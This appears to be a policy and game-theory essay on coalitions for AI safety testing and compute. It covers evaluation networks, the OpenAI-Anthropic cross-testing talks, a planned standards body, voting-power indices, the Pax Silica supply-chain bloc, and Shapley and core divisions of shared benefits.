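Publishing safety methods also benefits companies outside the coalition, and some members may intend this. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's founders expected other companies to adopt the safety techniques it published. He considers this part of the company's purpose, so not every member will see an outsider's free use of its work as a loss.

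Members have another reason to keep test questions secret, besides making outsiders pay. According to the Canadian institute's post on openness, which AISI summarises, disclosure can contaminate the data. If a model is trained on the test questions, it can score well because it has already seen the answers, which makes the test less useful to members and outsiders alike.

A developer usually decides what confidential information about its model others may see. For example, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of the models' architecture. METR will publish its analysis, which Anthropic cannot forbid, though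 it can ask METR to black out information in a few categories defined in advance. Outside Anthropic, only these six people will see most of the evidence behind the published conclusions. A coalition of any size would have to negotiate with Anthropic to get that evidence for all its members.

### Ten members: the international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded the network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

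One of its joint exercises tested whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages, which is the kind of blind spot in the example above. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A coalition with members in Nairobi, Seoul and Paris is well placed to test this, and a fourth English-speaking institute would have added much less.

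The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains that agents create new risks if testers check only the final answer and not how the system reached it. For example, an agent might complete a purchase correctly but send a customer's details to the wrong company on the way.

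The department names the same nine participants for both exercises, and the United States is not among them. So the network's third exercise apparently went ahead without the member that founded the network. The United States didn't leave, however. CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST still counted the United States as a member in February 2026.

Even the figure of nine does not reliably show how many groups did the testing. Australia alone drew on researchers from five organisations, including a university institute and a security company. One member with five outside teams may add more variety than several members that all use the same contractor.

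Both exercises were designed to improve testing methods, not to measure how many more flaws nine institutes find than one, so they cannot confirm the figures in the detection example. They do show that nine government bodies can work on the same test, which is harder than exchanging finished reports.

The network's most concrete joint product is its guide for outside evaluators, which it completed around the time of its 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to AISI, the guide covers choosing objectives and test questions, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full ability, and keeping records. The network could build on its earlier list of good practices. NIST claims that the consensus behind that list reflects much of CAISI's own work, including a draft guide. NIST has an interest in stressing the American contribution, but if its account is right, the best-prepared member did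 most of the work of writing guidance, and the others mainly had to review and accept it.

A common guide lets institutes compare results by giving them the same settings and scoring rules, but it also makes them more likely to miss the same flaws. The network could reduce this risk by asking members to run a common core of tests and spend the rest of their time on their own methods.

Political differences may limit what ten members can agree on. NIST says CAISI participates to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Other governments can share a method for logging test results without sharing those aims. They would find it harder to agree on how dangerous a model must be before someone delays its release, and the guide covers measurement without addressing that threshold.

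### Two members: the talks between OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for weaknesses and dangerous behaviour, The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Each company would have accessed the other's commercial models through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, and promised not to keep the other's data. The agreement would not have covered unreleased models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the report.

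Accounts differ on what happened next. On 22 September, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, treated the negotiations as still under way. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. He relied on another outlet's summary of the coverage, so his account is weak evidence on its own. But The Information also wrote that the companies had "neared" a deal, and according to the Chinese summary, the talks took place earlier in the year, so they had probably stopped, at least for a time. None of these accounts reports a signed agreement.

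In the detection example, adding one outside tester to a company's own team raises the chance of finding a flaw from 20 to 36 percent, the largest gain from any added tester. A rival's experts may also be unusually useful, because they know how such models fail but did not make the same design choices. Still, both companies build similar systems, so they may share some blind spots that a bank or a hospital would not have.

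Limiting the agreement to released models would have reduced its value, because customers would already be using a model by the time a rival found a dangerous flaw in it. But it would also have made the agreement easier to accept, since neither company would have had to show the other what it was about to launch.

Ehsan expects such a cross-testing agreement to last only if a rule imposes it on everyone, because a company that stays out avoids the risks. A company that lets a rival test its model reveals the model's weaknesses, and the rival could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. If the company ignored a rival's written warnings and someone was harmed, those warnings could also count against it in court.

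The reported terms address part of this. Customers already use the commercial models through the same kind of interface, so a rival would learn less than Ehsan suggests, and the promise not to keep data is meant to prevent the copying he describes. The legal risk is harder to remove, and it would arise with two members as much as with ten, since one documented warning is enough to create it.

More members would make cross-testing much more cumbersome. If every company tests every other, two companies need two sets of tests, three need six, and six need thirty. A common tester would need only one set per company. It could also hide which company had spotted a problem first. But every model would then be subject to the same tester's blind spots, whereas cross-testing among six companies would have five rivals examine each model.

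### Three members: the planned standards body

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

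The new body would be based on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The body would write common rules on how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents and who qualifies as an outside auditor. The reports do not specify what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

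Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not decided the membership terms of their planned AI safety body, or whether it would run tests itself or leave them to others, such as CAISI, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the body could shut out competitors, especially open-model developers, because the founders would help decide which models need testing and what the tests require.

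Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to a similar group, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft and which also works on safety and industry standards. 李 expects the new body to have more power to enforce its rules and perhaps a direct part in testing. A person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation. That doubt is reasonable while the new body's powers are undefined. Three companies would do more for safety by accepting binding tests than four would by only exchanging advice.

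Whether to admit more companies depends partly on how far they would weaken the rules. Suppose five developers each account for a fifth of the total risk, and a strict standard halves the risk from any company that follows it. If three companies adopt it, the total risk falls by 30 percent. If all five join but insist on a weaker standard, and all of them follow it, it must cut each company's risk by at least 30 percent to do as well, which is three fifths as much as the strict standard does.

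Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and the company thinks each developer should be responsible for its own products. Admitting Meta would bring more models under the standards body's rules, but if those rules needed unanimous agreement, they might require little.

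Government support could help with some of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for common safety standards among companies in democratic countries, but warns that some useful coordination is legally difficult without government help. His warning is specifically about limits on the pace of AI development, and agreeing on how to test a model may be easier.

Meta signed a White House accord on AI with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX. The six agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company can do this alone, without showing a rival its models or accepting a rival's test. That may be why a company that opposes industry-wide coordination could sign, although pressure from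 the White House may have mattered more.

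## Who controls a coalition as it grows

If the planned AI standards body admits Meta, Meta's influence on its standards will depend on the body's voting rule. A new member can block any decision that requires unanimity, but under majority rule its vote may never change a result. Outsiders have no reason to obey a vote they took no part in, so a coalition that wants to influence them needs to offer something they cannot easily get elsewhere.

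### How often a vote decides

A winning set is a group of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member has a veto if every winning set includes it. In the effective-size example, four members contribute 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. If they vote in proportion to their contributions and a proposal needs 51 percent, none of them has a veto, because even without the largest member the other three have 60 percent.

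The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf set out in 1965, measures a member's power by counting the groups of members that win with its vote and would lose without it.

| Winning set | Total votes | Members whose votes decide |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 30 | 70 | 40 and 30 |
| 40, 20 | 60 | 40 and 20 |
| 40, 30, 20 | 90 | 40 |
| 40, 30, 10 | 80 | 40 and 30 |
| 40, 20, 10 | 70 | 40 and 20 |
| 30, 20, 10 | 60 | 30, 20 and 10 |
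| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100 | None |

The member with a 40 percent share has a deciding vote in five winning combinations of members, the members with 30 and 20 percent in three each, and the member with 10 percent in one. The 30 percent member contributes half as much again as the 20 percent member but has no more power, because either can pass a proposal with the largest member's support, and without it each needs both of the other members.

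A small change in the threshold can shift the deciding votes. If a proposal needs 61 percent, the largest member gets a veto, because the other three reach only 60. The deciding votes then divide 5, 3, 1 and 1, from the largest member to the smallest. The member with 20 percent loses the most, because it and the largest member can no longer pass a proposal by themselves.

Now suppose the threshold is a simple majority and a fifth member joins with 30 units, so the total rises from 100 to 130 and a proposal needs more than 65. The table gives each member's chance of deciding the outcome if the others are equally likely to vote yes or no. With four members, for example, the other three can vote in eight ways, and the largest member decides the outcome in five of them.

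| Units contributed | Chance of deciding, four members | Chance of deciding, five members |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 in 8 (62.5%) | 10 in 16 (62.5%) |
| 30 | 3 in 8 (37.5%) | 6 in 16 (37.5%) |
| 20 | 3 in 8 (37.5%) | 2 in 16 (12.5%) |
| 10 | 1 in 8 (12.5%) | 2 in 16 (12.5%) |
| 30 (new) | – | 6 in 16 (37.5%) |

Only the member with 20 units loses influence. It used to be able to form a majority with the largest member, but their combined 60 units are no longer enough for one, and it now casts the deciding vote no more often than the member that contributes half as much. A government in that position might vote against admitting the newcomer even if the larger pool would give it more machine time.

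Growth can also give power to a member that had none. When the European Economic Community began in 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision by weighted vote needed 12 of the 17 votes. Because every other country had an even number of votes, the others could never total exactly 11, so Luxembourg's single vote could never change the outcome. After Britain, Ireland and Denmark joined in 1973, the Council used new weights, under which Luxembourg's votes could sometimes change the outcome.

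The Banzhaf index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, so it can mislead when some members are close allies. Suppose the two members with 30 units always vote together. They then need only one of the other three members for a majority, and those three can outvote them only by voting together. The pair has half of all the deciding votes, and the member with 40 units has the same number as the member with 10.

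### Riker's case for a coalition just large enough to win

Members may also want to keep a coalition small so that fewer of them share what it wins. The American political scientist William Riker developed this argument in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). It has four premises:

1. The members compete for a fixed prize, so whatever the winners gain, the losers lose.
2. A group with enough votes takes the whole prize, and further votes add nothing to it.
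3. The winners choose whom to include and can divide the prize as they like.
4. Everyone wants as large a share as possible and knows how many votes everyone else has.

A member whose votes the group doesn't need therefore takes a share of the prize without adding to it. The others gain by dropping that member, and they can keep dropping members until losing one more would end their majority.

Suppose the four members above compete for a prize of 120, with 51 percent needed to win, and the winners divide it in proportion to their votes. If all four join, the largest gets 48. It gets about 69 if it wins with only the 30 percent member and 80 if it wins with only the 20 percent member, so it prefers the smaller partner. The 30 percent member does best by joining the two smallest, which gives it 60, compared with about 51 if it joins the largest. The 20 percent member gets 40 whether it joins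 the largest member or the other two, so the two sides have to compete for its support.

Riker recognised that members often don't know exactly how many votes they have, so to be safe they build a larger coalition than they need. European governments fit only loosely his prediction that coalitions will be just large enough to win. Many have included parties whose votes they didn't need, and many others have governed without a majority.

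The main objection is to the first premise, because cabinet posts are a nearly fixed prize, while a compute pool can build a larger machine when another member pays in. If members share equally, they gain from admitting a newcomer whenever it adds more than each member's current share. For example, three members sharing 60 units have 20 each. A fourth that raises the total to 84 leaves everyone with 21, while one that raises it only to 75 leaves everyone with 18.75. In the earlier compute-pool example, the seven members would have lost the joint model if they had excluded an eighth to avoid sharing.

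Spare members also protect against broken promises, even if the prize is fixed. Suppose a coalition needs contributions from any three members to win a prize of 60, which all members split equally, and each member keeps its promise to contribute only 80 percent of the time. A group of three wins 51 percent of the time, so each member gets 10.2 on average. A group of four wins 82 percent of the time, and each member gets 12.3 on average. With a fifth member, the average share falls to 11.3, because the higher chance of winning no longer makes up for splitting the prize among more members. If members kept their promises 90 percent of the time, three would be the best number.

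If a group has exactly the votes it needs to act, any member can block it by leaving, and can therefore demand a larger share to stay. With one spare member, no single departure can block the group, as long as the rest can still agree.

Riker's argument applies best to things that members have to compete for, such as a fixed number of machine hours or the location of a headquarters. It applies poorly to published test results, because one member's use of them leaves no less for the others.

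### Voting rules for a larger coalition

The table shows how often a proposal passes if each member independently supports 90 percent of proposals. The last column shows how often a majority would overrule one particular member who objects.

| Members | Passes by unanimity | Passes by majority | Majority overrules one objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 99% | 95% |
| 11 | 31% | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |
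| 21 | 11% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In a coalition of 21 members, a unanimity rule could block almost nine in ten proposals even if each member supported nearly all of them. The actual share would depend on how often members agreed, and they could lower it by rewriting unpopular proposals or trading favours. Any member could also demand something in return for its consent, however little it contributed.

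Majority rule lets a large coalition act but gives a dissenting member almost no protection. A government that has paid for a third of a machine may not accept letting states that paid nothing decide who uses it. Weighting votes by contribution avoids this problem, and EuroHPC does this for some decisions about its machines.

Weighted votes can leave the smaller members with no power. In the earlier example of four states that contribute 25 units each, a fifth state that joins with 300 units gets 75 percent of the votes. Under majority rule, the four founders' votes can then no longer change any decision. If the founders insist on an 80 percent threshold before the fifth state joins, the newcomer has a veto but needs the support of at least one founder to pass a proposal.

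### Intelsat: a leader that could block but not decide alone

Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964 that built and ran communications satellites, used a similar rule. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed it in 2025 as a model for developing advanced AI jointly. Members invested according to their expected use of the satellites, and their votes were based on their investment. The United States, through the company Comsat, had about 61 percent, Western Europe about 30.5 percent, and Canada, Japan and Australia about 8.5 percent together.

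The United States started with 61 percent of the votes, enough to decide everything under a simple majority. But major decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own votes, or 73.5 percent at the start. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but it needed partners to pass one. The Western Europeans could also block a major decision if they all voted against it, because the other members, including the United States, had only 69.5 percent.

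The founders also planned for growth by limiting countries that joined later to a combined 17 percent of the shares. Each original member gave up the same proportion of its shares to make room, so the American share could fall only to about 50.6 percent, however many countries joined. New members gained a say in decisions but could not change who had the veto.

Other members accepted this as an interim arrangement and negotiated a different one, which took effect in 1973. It limited each member of the governing board to 40 percent of the votes. An important decision needed either two thirds of the votes, cast by at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, regardless of their share of the votes. A country with 40 percent could still prevent the others from reaching two thirds, but it needed three allies on the board to block the second route.

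Intelsat shows that states will join a project in which one of them has a veto, at least if they can expect to renegotiate. But the United States' reason for sharing control applies less to AI. An international telephone link needs a ground station at each end, so the United States could not build a worldwide network without foreign partners. An American AI company can sell its services abroad without giving its customers any votes. However, it depends on foreign suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines, and the countries where those suppliers are based are in a better position than customers to ask for a share of control.

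### A council that begins with two members

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition that would stop the development of AI far more capable than humans until the world can do it safely. They want as many countries as possible to join, but the Executive Council in charge would start with only two members, the United States and China. Their reasons are that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a small council can change the rules faster.

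The council's two members, the United States and China, have equal votes. A majority therefore requires both, so each has a veto under either majority rule or unanimity. The council could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development, and the choice of voting rule would then matter. If three members decided by simple majority, any two could outvote the third, and the United States and China would lose their vetoes. If decisions needed all three, the newcomer would also have a veto. If decisions needed only the two founders' agreement, the newcomer's vote would never affect the outcome.

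If three states joined the two founders, the larger council could compromise by requiring both founders and at least one newcomer to agree to a decision. The newcomers could then block a decision if all three refused. Seven combinations of members could pass a decision. The Banzhaf count is the number of these in which a member's vote is essential, which is seven for each founder and one for each newcomer.

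These votes would matter because the council's rules would determine which AI models anyone could train. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so a new run of that size would be illegal. The parties could change these limits after the agreement took effect. Most member countries would have no seat on the council, so others could tighten or relax the limits that apply to them.

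The same proposal needs wide membership because one capable country outside the agreement could defeat its purpose. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before another country did. To bring others in, the coalition would offer security and access to AI infrastructure, use sanctions where necessary, and control exports of AI chips and the inputs for making them.

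### Why a scarce input counts for more than headcount

Suppose a country outside a coalition needs a machine that only one country makes and a mineral that ten countries sell. If the maker of the machine refuses to sell, the outsider cannot get one. To cut off the mineral, the coalition needs all ten sellers. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of joining the embargo, the chance that all ten do is only 35 percent. Adding twenty members that sell neither would not affect the outsider's access to the machine or the mineral.

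The last of ten sellers to join a coalition may add more control than the first nine combined, because until it joins, a country outside the coalition can still buy from it, perhaps at a higher price. A coalition with 95 percent of the world's supply may therefore have little control over a country that needs only 2 percent.

The chip supply chain has many such bottlenecks. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, there are more than 50 points at which one region controls over 65 percent of the world market. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and Taiwan and South Korea make most advanced chips. Trade penalties can also put pressure on non-members, but a country can replace an export market more easily than a machine that only one company makes.

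Refusing to sell gives outsiders a reason to develop their own supply. In the early 1970s, France and Germany needed an American rocket to launch Symphonie, their communications satellite. The United States agreed on the condition that the satellite would not compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments responded by developing the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979, and the United States lost much of its control over who could launch a satellite.

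Withholding an input also costs the seller money. In December 2025, the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Elcano Royal Institute attributes the decision partly to Nvidia's need for foreign revenue to pay for the next generation of chips. In the institute's view, Washington now aims to keep China a generation behind instead of cutting off its supply.

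### Pax Silica: 26 signatories and a few bottlenecks

Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains, began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The Elcano Royal Institute also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founding group. Membership then grew quickly:

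- In May 2026, the United States planned to announce Norway as the fifteenth member. The American official in charge, Jacob Helberg, stressed its sovereign wealth fund and its minerals in an interview with Banjo (2026), in *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group*.
- Nine more parties signed on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The EU signed the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).
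- The total reached 25 by August, as ITIF reports, and 26 by November, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.

On 15 November 2026, ten of them signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. The ten were the seven founders on ITIF's list plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The table shows the main things each can supply.

| Signatory | Main contribution |
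|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, design software, AI models |
| Japan | Ultra-pure materials and chipmaking equipment |
| South Korea | Memory chips and advanced manufacturing |
| Australia | Minerals |
| Singapore | Finance, logistics and data centres |
| United Kingdom | Finance, with $23.6 billion of venture capital in 2025 |
| Israel | Venture capital and technology companies |
| United Arab Emirates | Money from sovereign wealth funds |
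| Qatar | Investment money, natural gas and helium |
| India | Chip assembly, still at an early stage |

The signatories plan working groups on five subjects, including supply-chain cooperation and security, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

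Pax Silica's initial ten did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, which control the best-known bottlenecks in chipmaking. The Dutch signature would therefore add more control over outsiders than most others. Taiwan takes part and has endorsed the coalition without signing, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

A country can have some control over a bottleneck that it doesn't own. The United States cannot make ASML's machine itself, but its rules restrict sales to China of foreign goods made with even a small amount of American technology, and it has already pressed the Netherlands to stop some of ASML's exports. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and France now oppose the MATCH Act, an American bill that would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing in China. How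 much control the United States has depends on how easily ASML could replace the American parts and on how willing the Dutch government is to resist.

European governments would have more bargaining power if they negotiated together, like the two allied members in the voting example. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that this is why Washington prefers to deal with them one by one. The EU has since signed as a bloc, but Germany and Sweden, among others, have also signed individually, so Washington can still negotiate with each of them.

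China has scarce inputs too. It mines 69 percent of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90 percent, according to the Elcano Royal Institute. The Standard, citing the International Energy Agency, reports that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent. Adding Norway or Australia gives Pax Silica more ore, but its members still need somewhere to refine it. The Elcano Royal Institute expects some dependence on China to last at least a decade. In 2023, China put pressure on countries whose decisions it had no vote in by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

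The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, has grown from 29 founding members to 37. It has more members than the US-led Pax Silica, but size alone doesn't determine which coalition has more influence. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration, so membership alone doesn't oblige a country to join an embargo. Reuters described a draft US letter that would bar signatories from initiatives with conflicting expectations. If Washington sends it, Kazakhstan might have to choose between the two coalitions.

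Membership may matter more to a country that needs chips than to one that sells them. The Elcano Royal Institute distinguishes allies, which help build the supply chain, from clients, which buy from it on American terms. It expects allies to get priority if supplies run short. But this advantage depends on continued demand for the newest chips. The institute expects that if older chips become good enough for most uses, cheap, fast manufacturing will matter more, which would favour China and its partners in Southeast Asia.

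## How the benefits are divided among members

If a compute pool cannot run without a particular member, that member can ask for most of what the pool produces. How much it gets depends on the rule the members use to divide the benefits. A division that satisfies three members may not satisfy everyone after a fourth joins.

### Four answers for one cluster

Suppose a cluster needs 100 units of computing capacity and is worth 1 to the group that runs it. The coalition value v(S) of a group S is then 1 if the group has at least 100 units and 0 otherwise. Three members hold 60, 50 and 40 units. The 60-unit member can run the cluster with either of the others, but those two have only 90 units between them.

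The simplest division gives each member an equal share, v(N)/n, where N is the grand coalition of all n members. In this case, each share is 0.33.

Members can also divide the value in proportion to what they contribute. If cᵢ is member i's contribution, its share is

xᵢ = v(N) × cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

The 60-unit member then gets 60/150 = 0.40, and the others get 0.33 and 0.27.

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a third answer in 1953. The Shapley value pays each member its average added value over all orders of joining:

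φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(members before i, plus i) − v(members before i)].

Three members can join in six orders, and in each order one of them brings the total to 100 units or more.

| Order of joining | Member that completes the cluster |
|---|---|
| 60, 50, 40 | 50 |
| 60, 40, 50 | 40 |
| 50, 60, 40 | 60 |
| 50, 40, 60 | 60 |
| 40, 60, 50 | 60 |
| 40, 50, 60 | 60 |

The 60-unit member completes the cluster in four of the six orders in which the members can join, so it gets 2/3, and the others get 1/6 each. The 50-unit member gets no more than the 40-unit member because either one is enough for the 60-unit member to reach the threshold.

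The core is the set of divisions under which no group of members could do better by leaving together. A division is in the core if

- the shares add up to v(N), and
- for every group S, the shares of its members add up to at least v(S).

In the example, the members with 60 and 50 units together can get 1 without the third, so they must receive at least 1 between them, which leaves nothing for the 40-unit member. The same is true of the members with 60 and 40 units, which leaves nothing for the 50-unit member. The only division in the core therefore gives everything to the 60-unit member.

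| Division | 60 units | 50 units | 40 units | Could a pair do better by leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Proportional | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Core | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

Under the Shapley value, the members with 60 and 50 units together receive 0.83. They could leave, run the cluster on their own and share the extra 0.17.

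The core assumes that leaving costs nothing. If a breakaway pair had to spend 0.2 on new contracts and a new site, it would keep only 0.8, and the Shapley value would keep the coalition together. Proportional shares still would not, because they give the two possible pairs only 0.73 and 0.67. The core division gives two members nothing for their capacity, so even a small cost of taking part would keep them away.

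### Why a spare member can make every division unstable

If each of the three members instead holds 50 units, any two can run the cluster, so a division in the core must give every pair at least 1. The three pairs' shares would then add up to at least 3. That sum counts each member twice, so the members would need at least 1.5 in total. They have only 1, so the core is empty.

Suppose three members share a total benefit of 1 equally, so each gets about 0.33, but any two could get the full benefit without the third. Two of them can leave and take 0.5 each. The excluded member can then offer one of the two 0.6 and keep 0.4. The member now left out can make a similar offer, and so on without end.

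In any core division, a member can receive at most the value of the full coalition, v(N), minus what the others could get without it. If it received more, the others would gain by dropping it. When all three members hold 50 units, any two can obtain the full value without the third, so this limit is zero for each member even though there is a value of 1 to divide. When the members hold 60, 50 and 40 units, the limit is 1 for the 60-unit member and zero for the other two.

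If a pool has only two members with 50 units each, every division of the benefits is in the core, because neither member can run anything alone. Adding a third member protects the pool if one member breaks its promise, as in the earlier example with unreliable contributors, but no division is then stable.

The same thing can happen to a pool that depends on one member. Suppose a second member with 40 units joins the members with 60, 50 and 40. The cluster is still worth 1, but the three smaller members now have 130 units, so they can run it without the largest member. The core becomes empty, and the other divisions change as follows.

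| Member | Proportional share, before and after | Shapley value, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 60 units | 0.40 → 0.32 | 0.67 → 0.50 |
| 50 units | 0.33 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| 40 units | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| 40 units (new) | 0 → 0.21 | 0 → 0.17 |

All three existing members lose by admitting the newcomer if shares are proportional. Under the Shapley value, the newcomer's entire share comes from the 60-unit member, which is no longer indispensable, so the two smaller members have no reason to object. The rule for dividing benefits therefore affects who will vote to admit a new state.

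A pool with an empty core can still hold together, but it needs something besides the division of benefits to keep its members, such as a binding contract or a penalty for leaving.

Members can also find a use for the spare capacity. If every unit beyond the first 100 earns 0.01, three members with 50 units each produce 1.5 in total. Equal shares of 0.5 are then in the core, because a pair that left would earn 1, the same as it gets by staying. In the pool of 60, 50 and 40 units, the proportional shares of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 are also in the core.

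A testing coalition that shares secret test questions is easier to keep together, because an extra member doesn't use up the questions. Suppose a set of questions costs 6 to write and is worth 3 to each member. Two members break even, three gain 3 in total, and four gain 6, or 1.5 each if they share equally. If three of the four left, they would have to pay for their own questions and would gain 3 together, less than the 4.5 they get by staying. Each member adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one, a property called convexity. In convex games, the Shapley value is always in the core.

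This argument holds only if members who leave lose access to the questions. If the results are published, what a member can get alone depends on what the others continue to do, and the core as defined here does not account for this dependence.

### Shared investments that always have a core

A stable division is easier to find when members can buy capacity in any amount. *From Individual to Shared Ownership* (Yu, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models three data-centre operators that build a solar plant together. The operators share electricity, not computing power, but the calculation would be the same for a shared machine that could be built at any size, with cost proportional to size.

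In the model, each operator has its own hourly demand for electricity, and the members choose the plant size that maximizes their total benefit over 20 years. Games with this structure are called linear production games. The mathematician Guillermo Owen proved in 1975 that they always have a core, regardless of the number of members.

His proof also shows how to find a stable division. For each hour, the pool calculates how much the total benefit would rise if the members had one more unit of demand. It then pays each operator that amount for every unit of its own demand in that hour. A breakaway group could build the same kind of plant at the same unit cost, but it could not earn more from its members' demand than the pool already pays them.

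Yu and colleagues, using American prices and a government subsidy, calculate payments of $10.95 million, $10.70 million and $8.46 million to the three operators, a total of $30.113 million. The operators would gain $30.102 million if each built its own plant, so cooperating adds only about $11,000 over 20 years. Their demand patterns are too similar for sharing to help much. The division is in the core, but legal fees alone could exceed the gain from cooperating.

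A new member can change the prices sharply, even in a game that always has a core. Suppose one unit of computing needs one chip and one unit of electricity and is worth 1. One country has 60 chips, and another has electricity for 50. Together they can run 50 chips, which produces a value of 50. Electricity is the scarce input, so Owen's method gives all of that value to the country that supplies it.

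If a third country joins with enough electricity for 20 chips, the pool can run all 60 chips and has electricity left over. The price of electricity is then zero, so the country with the chips gets all 60. The core also contains less extreme divisions, but the country with electricity for 50 chips gets at most 40 in any of them, because the other two could earn 20 without it.

Uncertain income can also destabilize a division that looked stable when the members signed. In *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory*, Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025) studied a network operator and several service providers that jointly pay for computing equipment close to users. The operator resembles the 60-unit member because nobody can install the equipment without it.

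One study calculates a minimum probability that no group of members will be better off outside the full coalition. In its simulations, this minimum reaches 100 percent when the service providers are of similar size. It can be close to zero when revenues vary a lot, even though the investment is still likely to be profitable for everyone. A low minimum doesn't show that the coalition will probably fail, since the true probability that no group will be better off outside it may be much higher.

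### Why the price of a machine matters

Computing capacity often has to be bought in large pieces. The core may then be empty, meaning that however the benefits are divided, some group of members could do better on its own. Atay and Trudeau (2022), in *Queueing Games with an Endogenous Number of Machines*, examine groups that decide both how many machines to buy and who uses them first. Research groups face this choice when they can wait for specialised equipment or buy more.

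Suppose three members each have one job. A job occupies a machine for one period, and each period until a job is finished costs its owner 1. The members want to minimize the total cost of machines and waiting. Any two of them can leave and buy their own machines, so no pair will accept a combined bill higher than the total cost it would face if it left.

| Price of a machine | Lowest total cost for all three | Lowest cost for any pair | Most that the three will pay | Does a core exist? |
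|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 7.5 | No |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 10.5 | Yes |

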